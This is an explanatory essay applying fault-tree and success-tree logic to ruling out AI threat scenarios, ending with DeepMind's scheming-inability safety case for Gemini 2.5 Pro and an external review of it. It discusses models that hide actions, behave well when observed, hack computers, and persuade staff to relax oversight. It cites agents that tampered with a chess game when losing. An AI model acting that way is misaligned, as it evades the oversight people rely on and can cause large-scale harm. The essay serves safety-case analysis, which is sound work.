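# Minimal path sets and success trees in ruling out AI threat scenarios

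## Prerequisites, fault trees and cut sets

A threat scenario describes how a particular harm could come about. In AI safety, the harm might be a model escaping its developers' control, or a model giving an attacker help they could not have found elsewhere. Each scenario has prerequisites, such as the model being able to break into computers or pursuing aims nobody gave it. Developers and government institutes now test AI models for many of these prerequisites one at a time. When a test finds that one is absent, how much of the scenario this rules out depends on how the prerequisites combine.

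Safety engineers have a notation for this, the fault tree, which can be applied to AI with some difficulty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, observes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. The paper lists the engineering tradition behind fault trees as one of five that could help. It also warns that the classical method assumes analysts can name a system's failure modes in advance, an assumption that fits language models badly. This raises serious doubt about whether any given tree is complete, but it doesn't affect the tree's logic, which has to come first.

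### Capabilities, dispositions and outside conditions

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines a risk scenario as a sequence of causal steps from a hazard (the source of risk) to a realised harm. A scenario's prerequisites are the conditions those steps require. Suppose a model copies its own weights, the numbers that make it up, to a server its developers do not control. For this to happen, the model must be able to get past the security around those weights, it must be inclined to try, and there must be a network connection to the outside.

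The first is a capability, something the system can do. The second is a disposition, something the system tends to do or aim at, which much of the AI literature calls a propensity. The third is an outside condition, a fact about the users, the setting or the access people have given the system.

People who write about loss of control distinguish the first two, capability and disposition, in much the same way. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) named two requirements for the commonly discussed scenarios: AI systems with capabilities that could undermine human control, and the use of those capabilities, whether by design or because a technical fault produced unintended behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes propensities as how often and why systems use such capabilities. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on power-seeking in AI models,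 describes a case in which researchers told AI agents to win against a chess engine, and some agents that were losing manipulated the game or disabled the opponent. Those agents had both the capability to tamper with the game and the disposition to do so when losing, whereas a different model with the same capability might have played on.

Testers try to get a model's best performance to learn whether it can do something, but to learn whether it tends to do it, they have to watch what it does when nobody is pushing it that way. A negative result from one kind of test therefore can't replace a negative result from the other.

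In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's capabilities and propensities, which they call "intrinsic" factors, from three "extrinsic" factors, which are conditions outside the model: the deployment context (what people use the system for, and where), its affordances (the resources and openings it has for affecting the world) and its permissions (what it has authority to do with those resources and openings). They focus on the extrinsic factors because, in their view, nobody yet understands well enough how the intrinsic ones contribute to loss of control.

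### Building a tree

Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced fault trees in a September 1962 study of launch control safety for the Minuteman missile. Boeing's 1963 *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* adopted the method and its equivalent Boolean equations to estimate the probability that a missile would launch inadvertently or wrongly.

Engineers call the harm at the root of a fault tree the top event, and they have to define it with some care. In NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) point out that the top event for a crewed launcher could be loss of the vehicle, the crew or the mission, and that each would probably give a different tree. "Loss of control" of an AI system also has several meanings, which Stix and colleagues sort by severity and persistence, from a deviation that people can contain fairly easily up to human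 extinction. Findings that rule out extinction may not rule out the deviation.

The analyst works backwards from the top event in small steps, identifying at each step the immediate events that are necessary and sufficient for the event above. NASA's handbook uses the example of a tap that gives no water. The immediate cause is either that the tap has failed or that no water is reaching it, and only then does the analyst ask about the pipe behind the tap. The water company may turn out to have shut off the supply, but that is not the immediate cause. The analyst stops at events they choose not to break down any further. These basic events are the leaves of the tree, and in a threat scenario they are the prerequisites.

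Gates join each event to the ones below it. An OR gate's output occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, while an AND gate's output occurs only if all of them do. Under the rule in Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, the analyst uses an OR gate if an event would by itself cause the one above it, and otherwise works out what is necessary and sufficient to cause it and uses an AND gate.

Every event in a fault tree either occurs or does not. This fits a stuck valve, but an AI model's skill at breaking into computers comes in degrees. "The model can break into computer systems" is neither true nor false until someone decides which systems, with what tools and how reliably. Most leaves in a tree of AI prerequisites therefore contain an implicit threshold.

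### The structure function and minimal cut sets

A fault tree's structure function, usually written Φ, determines whether the top event occurs, given which basic events hold. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) defines it from the leaves upwards. A basic event has the value 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. An OR gate has the value 1 if any input is 1, and an AND gate has the value 1 if every input is 1. Φ is the value at the root.

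Their illustration is the "fish doorbell" in Utrecht. An underwater camera shows migrating fish waiting at a lock. Members of the public who see fish on the live stream can ring a virtual bell to alert the lock operator, who can also watch the stream himself. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails (E), or if the public (P) and the operator (O) both fail to act. With ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and":

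Φ = E ∨ (P ∧ O)

A cut set is a set of basic events that causes the top event if all of them occur. The doorbell has five: {E}, {P, O}, {E, P}, {E, O} and {E, P, O}. The last three contain more events than they need. In {E, P}, for example, the public's inattention adds nothing, since the power cut is enough. A minimal cut set is one that stops being a cut set if any event is removed. The doorbell has two, {E} and {P, O}.

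A minimal cut set need not be the one with the fewest members. {P, O} is larger than {E} but just as minimal, because it needs both of its members to cause the failure. Glossaries often define the term more loosely. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines it as "the smallest combination of component failures" that causes the system to fail, which could suggest that only the set with the fewest members counts.

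The minimal cut sets fully determine the structure function, because the top event occurs exactly when every event in at least one of them occurs. Each minimal cut set describes a distinct route to the harm. Writers on AI tend to call such a route a "risk pathway", which in fault tree terms is a cut set.

A tree built only from AND and OR gates is coherent, meaning that a further basic event can never undo the top event. Ruijters and Stoelinga note in *Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey of more than 150 papers, that some extensions allow a NOT gate, so that a further failure could make a failed system work again. They add that such a tree often indicates a modelling mistake.

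### An example with six prerequisites

The tree below is a teaching example, not a real threat model, and is small enough to check by hand. The top event is that an AI model causes large-scale harm or supplies help that someone else needed to cause it.

| | Prerequisite | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| G | The model has a lasting goal its developers did not intend | Disposition |
| A | The model is aware of its own situation, for instance of when people are testing it | Capability |
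| H | The model can hide its actions | Capability |
| C | The model can break into computer systems | Capability |
| M | A user wants to do harm | Outside condition |
| K | The user gets expert help from the model that he could not otherwise get | Capability, relative to outside sources of help |

K is harder to assess than the other prerequisites because it depends on both what the model knows and what the user could find in a library or get from another model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "marginal risk" for a similar comparison, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If equally good help is available elsewhere, K is absent. This doesn't make the world safer, but the harm no longer depends on this model and so falls outside the top event.

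In words, the tree looks like this:

- **Large-scale harm through the model** (OR gate)
  - The model acts against its developers' intentions (AND gate)
    - G, the unintended goal
    - The model has a way to pursue it (OR gate)
      - C, breaking into computer systems
      - The model works unnoticed (AND gate): A, awareness of its situation, and H, hiding its actions
  - Someone misuses the model (AND gate): M, the malicious user, and K, the expert help

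The thought behind the left-hand branch is that a model with a foreign goal could get what it needs by force, through hacking, or else by patience, behaving well under observation and concealing the rest. As a formula:

Φ = (G ∧ (C ∨ (A ∧ H))) ∨ (M ∧ K)

Multiplying out the first bracket, much as one would in ordinary algebra, gives

Φ = (G ∧ A ∧ H) ∨ (G ∧ C) ∨ (M ∧ K)

and the minimal cut sets can be read straight off: {G, A, H}, {G, C} and {M, K}. G belongs to two of them. Every other prerequisite belongs to one.

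Six prerequisites, each present or absent, make 64 possible situations. The harm occurs in 31 of them, and the three minimal cut sets account for all 31. Whether the harm occurs depends on which prerequisites are present, and their number is a poor guide. G and C are enough on their own, while A, H, C and M together complete no cut set. For a model with only G, A and M, Φ is 0 because A gives no cover without H, C is not there to replace that cover, and M needs K.

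The tree leaves out a good deal. It assumes that the model has some access to the outside world, which Stix and colleagues would treat as a separate prerequisite. It also assumes that a model with an unintended goal will use whatever abilities it has to pursue that goal, and that no one steps in to stop it. It includes only three routes, which is very few. According to NASA's handbook, even a professional fault tree covers only the faults its analyst judged realistic.

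### Safety cases and inability arguments

A fault tree shows how a harm could happen, whereas a developer who wants to release a model has to show that it is safe enough for a stated use. A structured argument for this, supported by evidence, is usually called a safety case. Aviation, nuclear power, rail and several other industries have long used them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what one might look like for advanced AI. It requires the probability of catastrophe during a fixed period of deployment to be below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%, but not to be zero.

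"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" distinguishes four kinds of argument for a safety case. An inability argument is meant to show that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A control argument is meant to show that it could not do so given the safeguards around it. A trustworthiness argument is meant to show that the system would not cause the harm even though it could. In the fourth kind, which is for much more powerful systems, people defer to the judgement of AI advisers they have reason to trust. In the six-prerequisite tree, an inability argument would address A, H, C and K, and a trustworthiness argument would address G. No test of the model provides evidence about M, because M is a fact about somebody else.

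The inability argument is the most developed of these, and Clymer and colleagues set out its usual steps. A red team, people whose job is to think like attackers, lists the strategies that users or the AI system itself could follow to cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies. The system must fail these tasks even after further training aimed at them. The developer must also show that this training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has, that the system will not gain the ability later in deployment, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the people and systems it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues say this last claim is especially hard to justify, because no red team will think of everything.

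The British government's AI Security Institute applies the scheme to hacking in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*. It splits cyber risk into combinations of an attacker, a means of harm and a target, then into practice hacking exercises, and then into evaluations of a model on those exercises. To save labour, it considers only the easiest routes, reasoning that a system that cannot manage those is very unlikely to manage the harder ones. The institute says that anyone who cites a capability test as proof of safety is already making an inability argument implicitly. It also concedes that the argument weakens as test results approach the danger thresholds.

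The claim that a model cannot break into computer systems is about C alone. Concluding from it that the model cannot cause large-scale harm, the top event, requires checking the whole tree, a step that is easy to skip when the tree isn't written down. The fault tree is better suited to showing that the harm is possible. Finding G and C in the same model is enough, whatever the other four prerequisites turn out to be, because together they form a complete cut set. Showing that the harm is impossible requires the tree's complement, the success tree, and the sets of absences it identifies.

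## Path sets and success trees

The fish doorbell has two minimal cut sets, {E} (no electricity) and {P, O} (neither the public nor the operator acts). If the electricity stays on and the operator acts, the lock opens whatever the public does. This makes {E, O} a path set, a set of basic events whose joint absence prevents the top event even if all the other basic events occur. {E, P} is another path set, but {P, O} is not one, because a power cut would keep the lock shut even if the public and the operator both acted.

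The name "path set" is unhelpful because it suggests a path to the harm. In NASA's handbook, Stamatelatos and colleagues offer "minimal prevention sets" as a more descriptive name for minimal path sets, but most of the literature has kept "path set". They also note that analysts often don't work these sets out. Cut sets are enough for an engineer who wants to know how a launcher might fail and how probable that is, but path sets matter to someone who wants to claim that the failure can't happen.

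### The definition, and what coherence adds

Let N be the set of all prerequisites in the tree, and write Φ(S) for the value of the structure function when the prerequisites in S are present and all others are absent. A set P is a path set if

Φ(N ∖ P) = 0

where N ∖ P means everything in N except the members of P. In words, the harm does not occur when everything in P is absent and everything outside P is present. P is a minimal path set if no smaller set inside it is also a path set. Caltais and colleagues use this definition.

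It tests only one state. Take {G, M} in the six-prerequisite tree, the absence of an unintended goal and of a malicious user. The other four prerequisites can each be present or absent, which makes 16 states in which G and M are both missing, and the definition looks at just the one where A, H, C and K are all present. The result extends to the other fifteen because the tree is coherent. Formally, Φ is coherent if

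S ⊆ T implies Φ(S) ≤ Φ(T)

so that adding a prerequisite can turn a 0 into a 1 but never a 1 into a 0. In any state where P is absent, the set S of things that are present lies inside N ∖ P. Hence Φ(S) ≤ Φ(N ∖ P) = 0, and the harm does not occur in that state either.

Trees of AND and OR gates are coherent because changing an input to such a gate from 0 to 1 never lowers the gate's output. This holds at every gate from the leaves up, so changing a leaf from 0 to 1 never lowers the root. In a tree with a NOT gate, the state with the most leaves at 1 may not be the worst one, so passing the one-state test proves much less.

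Coherence makes path sets useful as evidence. If G and M are absent, nobody has to find out whether the model can break into computers, because the answer doesn't affect the top event. Some definitions state this guarantee explicitly. Vatn (2011), in *Finding minimal cut sets in combined event‐ and fault tree systems*, defines a path set as basic events whose simultaneous non-occurrence "ensures" that the top event does not occur, which covers every combination of the other events. For a coherent tree, the two definitions give the same sets.

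*Structure functions and minimal path sets* (Marichal, 2014) adds two conditions. Applied to harms, they are Φ(∅) = 0, meaning that the harm does not occur when no prerequisites are present, and Φ(N) = 1, meaning that it occurs when all of them are. If Φ(N) were 0, the harm would be impossible and there would be nothing to test for. If Φ(∅) were 1, the harm would occur even without any prerequisites, so no path set would exist. The example tree meets both conditions.

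### Building the success tree

A success tree is the complement of a fault tree, and its top event is that the harm does not occur. Stamatelatos and colleagues define "success" in this narrow sense. A model that is useless or rude to its users still counts as a success if the harm does not occur.

Two rules of logic, De Morgan's laws, convert one tree into the other. With ¬ for "not":

¬(X ∧ Y) = ¬X ∨ ¬Y

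¬(X ∨ Y) = ¬X ∧ ¬Y

To stop two things from happening together it is enough to stop one of them, but to stop either from happening one must stop both. Applied all the way down a tree, the laws amount to a recipe: replace each event by its complement, each AND gate by an OR gate, and each OR gate by an AND gate. For the example, starting at the root:

¬Φ = ¬(G ∧ (C ∨ (A ∧ H))) ∧ ¬(M ∧ K)

= (¬G ∨ ¬(C ∨ (A ∧ H))) ∧ (¬M ∨ ¬K)

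= (¬G ∨ (¬C ∧ (¬A ∨ ¬H))) ∧ (¬M ∨ ¬K)

Written out as a tree, this is:

- **No large-scale harm through the model** (AND gate)
  - The model does not act against its developers' intentions (OR gate)
    - G is absent
    - The model has no way to pursue an unintended goal (AND gate)
      - C is absent
      - The model cannot work unnoticed (OR gate): A is absent, or H is absent
  - Nobody misuses the model (OR gate): M is absent, or K is absent

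The sensible way to build a success tree is to draw the fault tree first and convert it mechanically, rather than to start by asking what would keep everyone safe. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise against starting from success because people agree that a crash is a failure but argue about whether an aircraft that flies fast but not very far is a success. They cite the Minuteman missile, where three fault trees (for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a fault launch) gave a complete overview of the system. They estimate that a description in terms of success can require several hundred models. They also analyse a small two-valve system both ways and get essentially the same answer, but the failure analysis takes much less work.

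The same conversion can be done on the structure function. Let x be the list of 0s and 1s that records which prerequisites are present, and let 1 − x be the same list with every entry flipped. Marichal defines the dual function as

Φᴰ(x) = 1 − Φ(1 − x)

The dual function Φᴰ is easier to understand if its input is read as a list of absences. If G and M are marked 1 and everything else 0, then only G and M are absent. Flipping the list gives the state in which G and M have the value 0 and the rest have the value 1. Φ is 0 in that state, so Φᴰ is 1, which means that these absences prevent the harm. The sets on which Φᴰ equals 1 are therefore the path sets of the original tree, and they are also the cut sets of the tree with its gates swapped. Vatn states this as a theorem. In practice, a program written to find minimal cut sets will also find minimal path sets if it is given the swapped tree.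 Taking the dual twice gives back the original function.

### Why a path set must touch every cut set

There is a second way to find path sets, which needs no new tree and explains better what they do.

**Theorem.** In a coherent tree, P is a path set exactly when it shares at least one member with every minimal cut set.

The proof uses the fact that the top event occurs exactly when all the events in at least one minimal cut set occur. Suppose P shares no events with some minimal cut set Q. In the state used to define a path set, every event outside P occurs. That includes every event in Q, so the top event occurs and P is therefore not a path set.

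Now suppose P does share a member with every minimal cut set. In the same state everything in P is absent, so each minimal cut set lacks at least one of its members. None is complete, the harm does not occur, and P is a path set. ∎

A hitting set of a list of sets is a set that shares a member with every set on the list. The minimal path sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the minimal cut sets. Because the dual of the dual is the original tree, the minimal cut sets are also the minimal hitting sets of the minimal path sets. A cut set and a path set must overlap, because otherwise the whole cut set could be present while the whole path set was absent, and the harm would both occur and not occur.

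Each member of a minimal path set blocks at least one minimal cut set that no other member blocks, since otherwise one could drop it. Caltais and colleagues call a basic event irrelevant if it can never make the difference between failure and no failure, and they note that such an event belongs to no minimal cut set. It therefore belongs to no minimal path set either, so it is not a prerequisite worth testing for. Suppose an analyst added to the example a fourth route that needed G, C and a talent for persuasion. G and C are already enough for the harm, so persuasion is irrelevant to this tree, and proving that the model could not persuade anybody would do nothing to rule the harm out.

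### The six minimal path sets of the example

The minimal cut sets of the example are {G, A, H}, {G, C} and {M, K}. A hitting set that contains G blocks both {G, A, H} and {G, C}, so it needs only M or K besides, which gives {G, M} and {G, K}. A hitting set without G must contain C to block {G, C}, A or H to block {G, A, H}, and M or K to block {M, K}. The two choices, A or H and M or K, give four more sets.

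| Minimal path set | Blocks {G, A, H} with | Blocks {G, C} with | Blocks {M, K} with |
|---|---|---|---|
| {G, M} | G | G | M |
| {G, K} | G | G | K |
| {A, C, M} | A | C | M |
| {A, C, K} | A | C | K |
| {H, C, M} | H | C | M |
| {H, C, K} | H | C | K |

Multiplying out the success tree's formula gives the same six combinations. The six prerequisites form 64 possible sets, of which 33 are path sets, and each path set contains at least one of the six combinations in the table.

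To check {A, C, M} by hand, set A, C and M to 0 and G, H and K to 1:

Φ = (1 ∧ (0 ∨ (0 ∧ 1))) ∨ (0 ∧ 1) = 0

This set is therefore a path set, and it is minimal because restoring any one member completes a cut set. If A returns, the model has G, A and H. If C returns, it has G and C. If M returns, a malicious user has access to a model that can help him. As with cut sets, a minimal path set need not be the smallest path set.

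If testers later discover that A is present after all, {A, C, M} no longer guarantees that the harm won't occur. The harm might still be avoided because H or G is absent, but avoiding it now depends on conditions outside the set.

{A, C} fails the test. With A and C at 0 and everything else at 1:

Φ = (1 ∧ (0 ∨ (0 ∧ 1))) ∨ (1 ∧ 1) = 1

A model that cannot tell when it is being tested and cannot break into anything can still tell a malicious user what he needs to know. {A, C} shares no element with {M, K}, so it is not a path set for the top event. It does exclude the whole left-hand branch, which makes it a path set for the intermediate event "the model acts against its developers' intentions". A developer with good evidence for both absences has therefore established something about the model's own conduct, but it would be a mistake to report this as a finding about the top event.

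Sets like {A, C} also come up in explaining a harm that has already happened. Caltais and colleagues apply Halpern and Pearl's theory of actual causality, which concerns what caused a particular event in the circumstances that held at the time, to fault trees. They prove that, under one version of the theory, the causes among the basic events are the minimal path sets of the part of the tree that came true. If the harm occurred with every prerequisite present except K, the misuse branch did not come true, and the rest of the tree has the minimal path sets {G}, {A, C} and {H, C}. The absence of A and C together would have prevented this particular harm, but only because K happened to be missing, which nobody would have been justified in assuming in advance.

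### Proving a harm possible and proving it impossible

If every member of a cut set is present, the harm can occur, and if every member of a path set is absent, it cannot. Often an analyst can confirm neither condition. Someone who knows only that A and C are absent has neither a complete cut set nor a complete path set, so he cannot tell whether the harm can occur.

Finding G and C in the same model proves that the harm is possible, even if the analyst left out part of the tree. But to prove that the harm is impossible, the analyst must know every route to it and show that each one is blocked.

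A check that Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend for any finished fault tree shows this. The analyst takes the smallest success paths and asks whether they really would prevent the top event. In the example, the smallest are {G, M} and {G, K}. Suppose a model has no unintended goal and can offer no advice that a user couldn't get elsewhere, but has everything else on the list, and its user means harm. Large-scale harm is still possible, because the model is good at breaking into computers and the user can tell it to do so without needing any advice himself.

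The tree lacked the route {C, M}. After it is added, the three old cut sets are still sufficient, but {G, K} is no longer a path set because it shares no member with {C, M}. {G, C, K} replaces it, which requires proving one more absence. The other five minimal path sets remain only because each happened to contain C or M already.

### How many there are, and the cost of finding them

Three cut sets and six path sets is a mild case. Consider a harm with n separate routes, each of which needs two prerequisites that no other route uses:

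Φ = (a₁ ∧ b₁) ∨ (a₂ ∧ b₂) ∨ … ∨ (aₙ ∧ bₙ)

There are n minimal cut sets, one for each pair. A minimal path set contains exactly one member of each pair, so there are 2ⁿ minimal path sets, each with n members. Ten routes give 1,024 minimal path sets, and twenty give 1,048,576. With twenty such routes, two positive findings can therefore show that the harm is possible, but ruling it out takes at least twenty negative findings.

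*BFL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2022) contains a small tree of this shape with n = 2. It models how the coronavirus might reach a building site. Either an infected worker joins the team (IW) and a detection error lets him through (H3), or the team uses an infected object (IT) after a disinfection error (H2). The two minimal cut sets are {IW, H3} and {IT, H2}, and the four minimal path sets are {IW, IT}, {IW, H2}, {H3, IT} and {H3, H2}.

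The list of minimal path sets can be shorter than the list of minimal cut sets. Vatn gives an example with the minimal cut sets {B5, B6}, {B5, B7} and {B5, B2}. Since B5 is part of every route, there are only two minimal path sets: {B5} and {B6, B7, B2}. The list of path sets is short when many routes share prerequisites and long when the routes have nothing in common.

Drawing the success tree takes little work, because each gate needs only one swap. Listing all its minimal sets is much harder. With n separate pairs, the complete list has 2ⁿ entries, so any method takes exponentially long to write it out. Caltais and colleagues report that the existing methods for finding all minimal cut sets are typically exponential in the size of the tree in the worst case, and differ in how well they perform on typical trees. The same is true for path sets, because swapping the gates turns one problem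 into the other. They also reduce the related task of finding all causes of a failure that has occurred to listing minimal path sets. For this task, they give an upper bound proportional to 2ᵐ times the number of connections in the tree, where m is the number of basic events.

If an analyst already has one of the two lists, he can get the other by algebra. Marichal gives a method that works on ordinary polynomials. For variables that are always 0 or 1, "x or y" is x + y − xy, and any variable equals its own square. Suppose the known list is {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4}. A hitting set needs a member from each, so one multiplies three "or" expressions together:

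(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃)(x₃ + x₄ − x₃x₄) = x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₂x₄ − x₁x₂x₃ − x₂x₃x₄

The products that contain no other product are x₁x₃, x₂x₃ and x₂x₄, and they give the other list: {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. The method is exact, but the number of such products can still grow exponentially. A polynomial for twenty separate pairs would contain more than a million of them.

An argument that a harm is impossible needs only one path set, and one is easy to find. Checking a proposed path set takes a single evaluation of Φ. The procedure for finding a minimal one starts with every prerequisite absent and restores them one at a time, leaving out any that would bring about the harm. The example can be worked in the order G, A, H, C, M, K. G and A can be restored. H would complete {G, A, H} and C would complete {G, C}, so both are left out. M can be restored, but K cannot. The prerequisites left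 out form the minimal path set {H, C, K}. The reverse order gives {G, M}. Coherence guarantees that one pass is enough, because a prerequisite that would bring about the harm when first considered would still do so after others are restored.

The procedure needed six evaluations here, whereas checking every state would have taken 64. It does not identify which minimal path set is easiest to establish with evidence, which is usually what a developer wants to know. Nicoletti and colleagues designed a formal language for asking about particular cases, such as which minimal path sets remain if a given event has not occurred. When a set lacks the property that the analyst asked about, their software method constructs a counterexample that shows why.

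### Other meanings of "path"

The AI literature calls a cut set a "risk pathway", and confusing this with a path set reverses the argument. Removing one prerequisite from a risk pathway closes that pathway but may leave all the others open, whereas the absence of every prerequisite in a path set closes them all.

Reliability engineers have another usage. In a reliability block diagram, each component of a system is a block, and the system works if an unbroken chain of working blocks runs from one end to the other. Stamatelatos and colleagues draw one for a fuel system, with two lines of valves between the fuel supply and the motor. Here a structure function of 1 means that the system works, so Marichal defines a path set as a set of components that keep the system working if they all work.

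For machines, the two usages rarely clash. In another example from the NASA handbook, a pair of pumps supplies water through a single valve, and the water stops if the valve fails closed or both pumps fail. A reliability engineer would list the valve and pump 1 as a path set because the water flows when both work. A fault tree analyst would list the failure of the valve and the failure of pump 1 because the water flows when neither failure occurs. Both lists describe the same condition. The usages do clash when someone draws a block diagram of an attack. The system is now the attack, and its working components are the attacker's prerequisites. {G, C} becomes a path set because G and C together make the attack work, and {G, M} becomes a cut set. A reader who doesn't notice that the terms have swapped will mistake a set of conditions that makes the attack work for proof that it can't happen.

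Even within fault tree analysis, the formal definitions of a path set differ slightly. Caltais and colleagues test the state in which the set's members are absent and everything else is present. Nicoletti and colleagues use a list of event statuses, with a 1 for each event that has occurred, and call the list a path set if the structure function is 0 for it. Such a list describes a safe state, not a set of events whose absence would guarantee safety. They define a minimal path set as one that contains no smaller path set, which taken literally leaves only the state in which nothing has occurred. They clearly don't intend this, since they list the four usual sets for their building site and describe them as events that keep the system running when they do not fail. In the six-prerequisite example, the literal definition would make {A, C} a path set, because a model with only A and C causes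 no harm. But {A, C} is not a path set in the sense needed to rule out the harm, because M and K remain when A and C are absent.

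## When one negative finding is enough

Every minimal path set of the six-prerequisite tree has at least two members, so no single negative finding rules out its top event. In Vatn's small example, the absence of B5 alone was enough, because B5 belonged to all three minimal cut sets.

In any coherent tree, {x} is a path set exactly when x belongs to every minimal cut set. This is the rule that a path set must share a member with every minimal cut set, applied to a set with one member.

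Such a prerequisite is necessary for the harm, meaning the harm never occurs without it. This is easy to confuse with being necessary for one route, which is true of every member of a minimal cut set. A model that takes the route {G, C} needs to break into computers (C), but a model with G, A and H can cause the harm without C, and so can a malicious user with expert help.

Of the six prerequisites, G comes closest to being necessary for the top event. It belongs to both minimal cut sets of the intermediate event "the model acts against its developers' intentions", so {G} is a path set for that event. A convincing trustworthiness argument, which addresses G, would be enough to rule out that event but would not rule out misuse.

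Some necessary prerequisites are too trivial to use. The example tree takes for granted that the model is running somewhere. If R stands for that condition, Φ becomes

Φ = R ∧ ((G ∧ A ∧ H) ∨ (G ∧ C) ∨ (M ∧ K))

and {R} is a path set. Nobody would dispute it, but it is no help to a developer who wants people to use the model. He needs something that the harm requires and ordinary use does not.

A single negative finding is most useful when the tree has only one minimal cut set. Every member of that set is then necessary, so if a route has five prerequisites, the absence of any one of them is enough to rule out the scenario. This is probably why arguments from a single absence so often begin with a single scenario.

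### Routes with nothing in common

If a tree has k cut sets, no two of which share a prerequisite, then every path set has at least k members, because it needs a different prerequisite from each cut set. In the example, {G, C} and {M, K} share no prerequisites, so at least two prerequisites must be absent to rule out the harm, and the absence of G and M is enough.

The true minimum can be higher than this bound. For example, if a harm needs any two of the abilities a, b and c, the minimal cut sets are {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. Any two of these sets overlap, so the bound is 1, but no ability belongs to all three, so every path set has at least two members. A single negative finding is enough only if the same ability is shared by all the routes to the harm, rather than a different one by each pair.

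The bound holds even if the tree is incomplete, because a forgotten route can increase the number of absences required but can't reduce it. An analyst who has found two separate routes can therefore conclude that one negative finding is not enough without having found all the others. To conclude that a particular finding is enough, the analyst would have to know that it rules out every route.

Merging prerequisites can make the bound seem to disappear. If an analyst replaces A, H, C and K with one leaf, "the model has a dangerous capability", the absence of that leaf rules out the harm. But showing that the leaf is absent means showing that all four capabilities are absent, which takes one or two more findings than a minimal path set requires. It is therefore worth checking how many findings a leaf contains before accepting that one negative finding is enough.

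### How a supposed necessity fails

People usually conclude that something is necessary after imagining one scenario in detail, and the easiest mistake is to overlook another route. Someone who pictures a patient model that behaves well under observation will think the model must be able to hide, but in the example, the route through C requires no hiding.

A condition can also stop being necessary when something outside the model supplies what the model lacks. Suppose a user gives the model a working intrusion tool (condition T). Each C in the tree should then become C ∨ T, which adds the cut set {G, T} alongside {G, C}. Testing the model without the tool would correctly show that C is absent, but the harm would still be possible. Every minimal path set that contained C must now also contain T, so {A, C, M} becomes {A, C, T, M}, while {G, M} is unchanged. This problem is especially likely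 with language models because people routinely connect them to tools, documents and stored memory that the tested model did not have.

Most leaves also contain an implicit threshold for how capable the model must be. A model that could hide its actions from a trained investigator could also hide them from a busy colleague, but the reverse is not true. If the harm requires deceiving only the colleague, a finding that the model can't deceive the investigator doesn't rule it out. Setting the threshold too low is safer than setting it too high. The analyst will count some harmless models as capable, which costs the developer money but doesn't produce a false assurance.

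Finally, the argument may be about one event and the conclusion about a broader one. The broader event includes every route to the narrower one and may add others that lack the prerequisite the old routes share. For example, {G} stops being a path set when the event widens from the model's own conduct to large-scale harm, because this adds the route {M, K}, which doesn't require G.

In each case the tree has a minimal cut set without the supposedly necessary member, but the remedies differ. An overlooked route calls for a further finding, a substitute calls for limits on what people connect to the model, and a high threshold calls for a new test. A broad conclusion may only need rewording.

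### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, which the company defines as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned objectives, meaning ones its developers did not intend. Phuong and colleagues argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm by scheming. One is stealth, the ability to evade oversight, at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which it runs. By their argument, showing that the model lacks either ability is enough to rule out such harm.

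These are stricter versions of H and A in the example tree. The case grants that the model may be misaligned, which fixes G at 1, and leaves

Φ = A ∧ H

The only minimal cut set is {A, H}, and the minimal path sets are {A} and {H}. If the premise is right, DeepMind can rule out the harm by showing that either ability is missing.

Phuong and colleagues justified the stealth requirement by analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under comparable oversight would need comparable skill. For the awareness requirement, they cited expert consensus, including a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra on how a trained model might come to deceive its overseers. They then tested the model on five stealth tasks and eleven awareness tasks and concluded that it lacked the required abilities.

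The approach is attractive because it doesn't require proof that a model has no unintended goals, which nobody knows how to provide. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) credit it for this. They also find its structure and many of its weak points more openly stated than in most published justifications for releasing a model, but they reject its central step.

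The review team had six members, who each gave about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months altogether. Contact with DeepMind was limited to a clarification of the main claim at the start and a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Each member first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid groupthink. The team then checked the logic step by step, drew up its own list of routes to severe harm and weighed the test results. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to counter the confirmation bias of people who write safety cases for their own products. They claim to have shown only that the case fails to exclude severe harm, not that such harm will occur.

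### From "or" to "and"

Barrett and colleagues argue that a model could cause severe harm with either stealth or situational awareness alone. A model without situational awareness might still have the relevant information in its context window, the text it is given to work from. A model without stealth could persuade employees to relax their oversight, or act openly if the people in charge approved of what it was doing. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection, which lends some support to the point about persuasion.

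The reviewers therefore recommend replacing the disjunctive argument, "the model lacks stealth or lacks awareness", with a conjunctive one, "the model lacks stealth and lacks awareness". If either ability is enough for a misaligned model, then Φ = A ∨ H. The minimal cut sets {A} and {H} are disjoint, so at least two absences are needed, and the only minimal path set is {A, H}.

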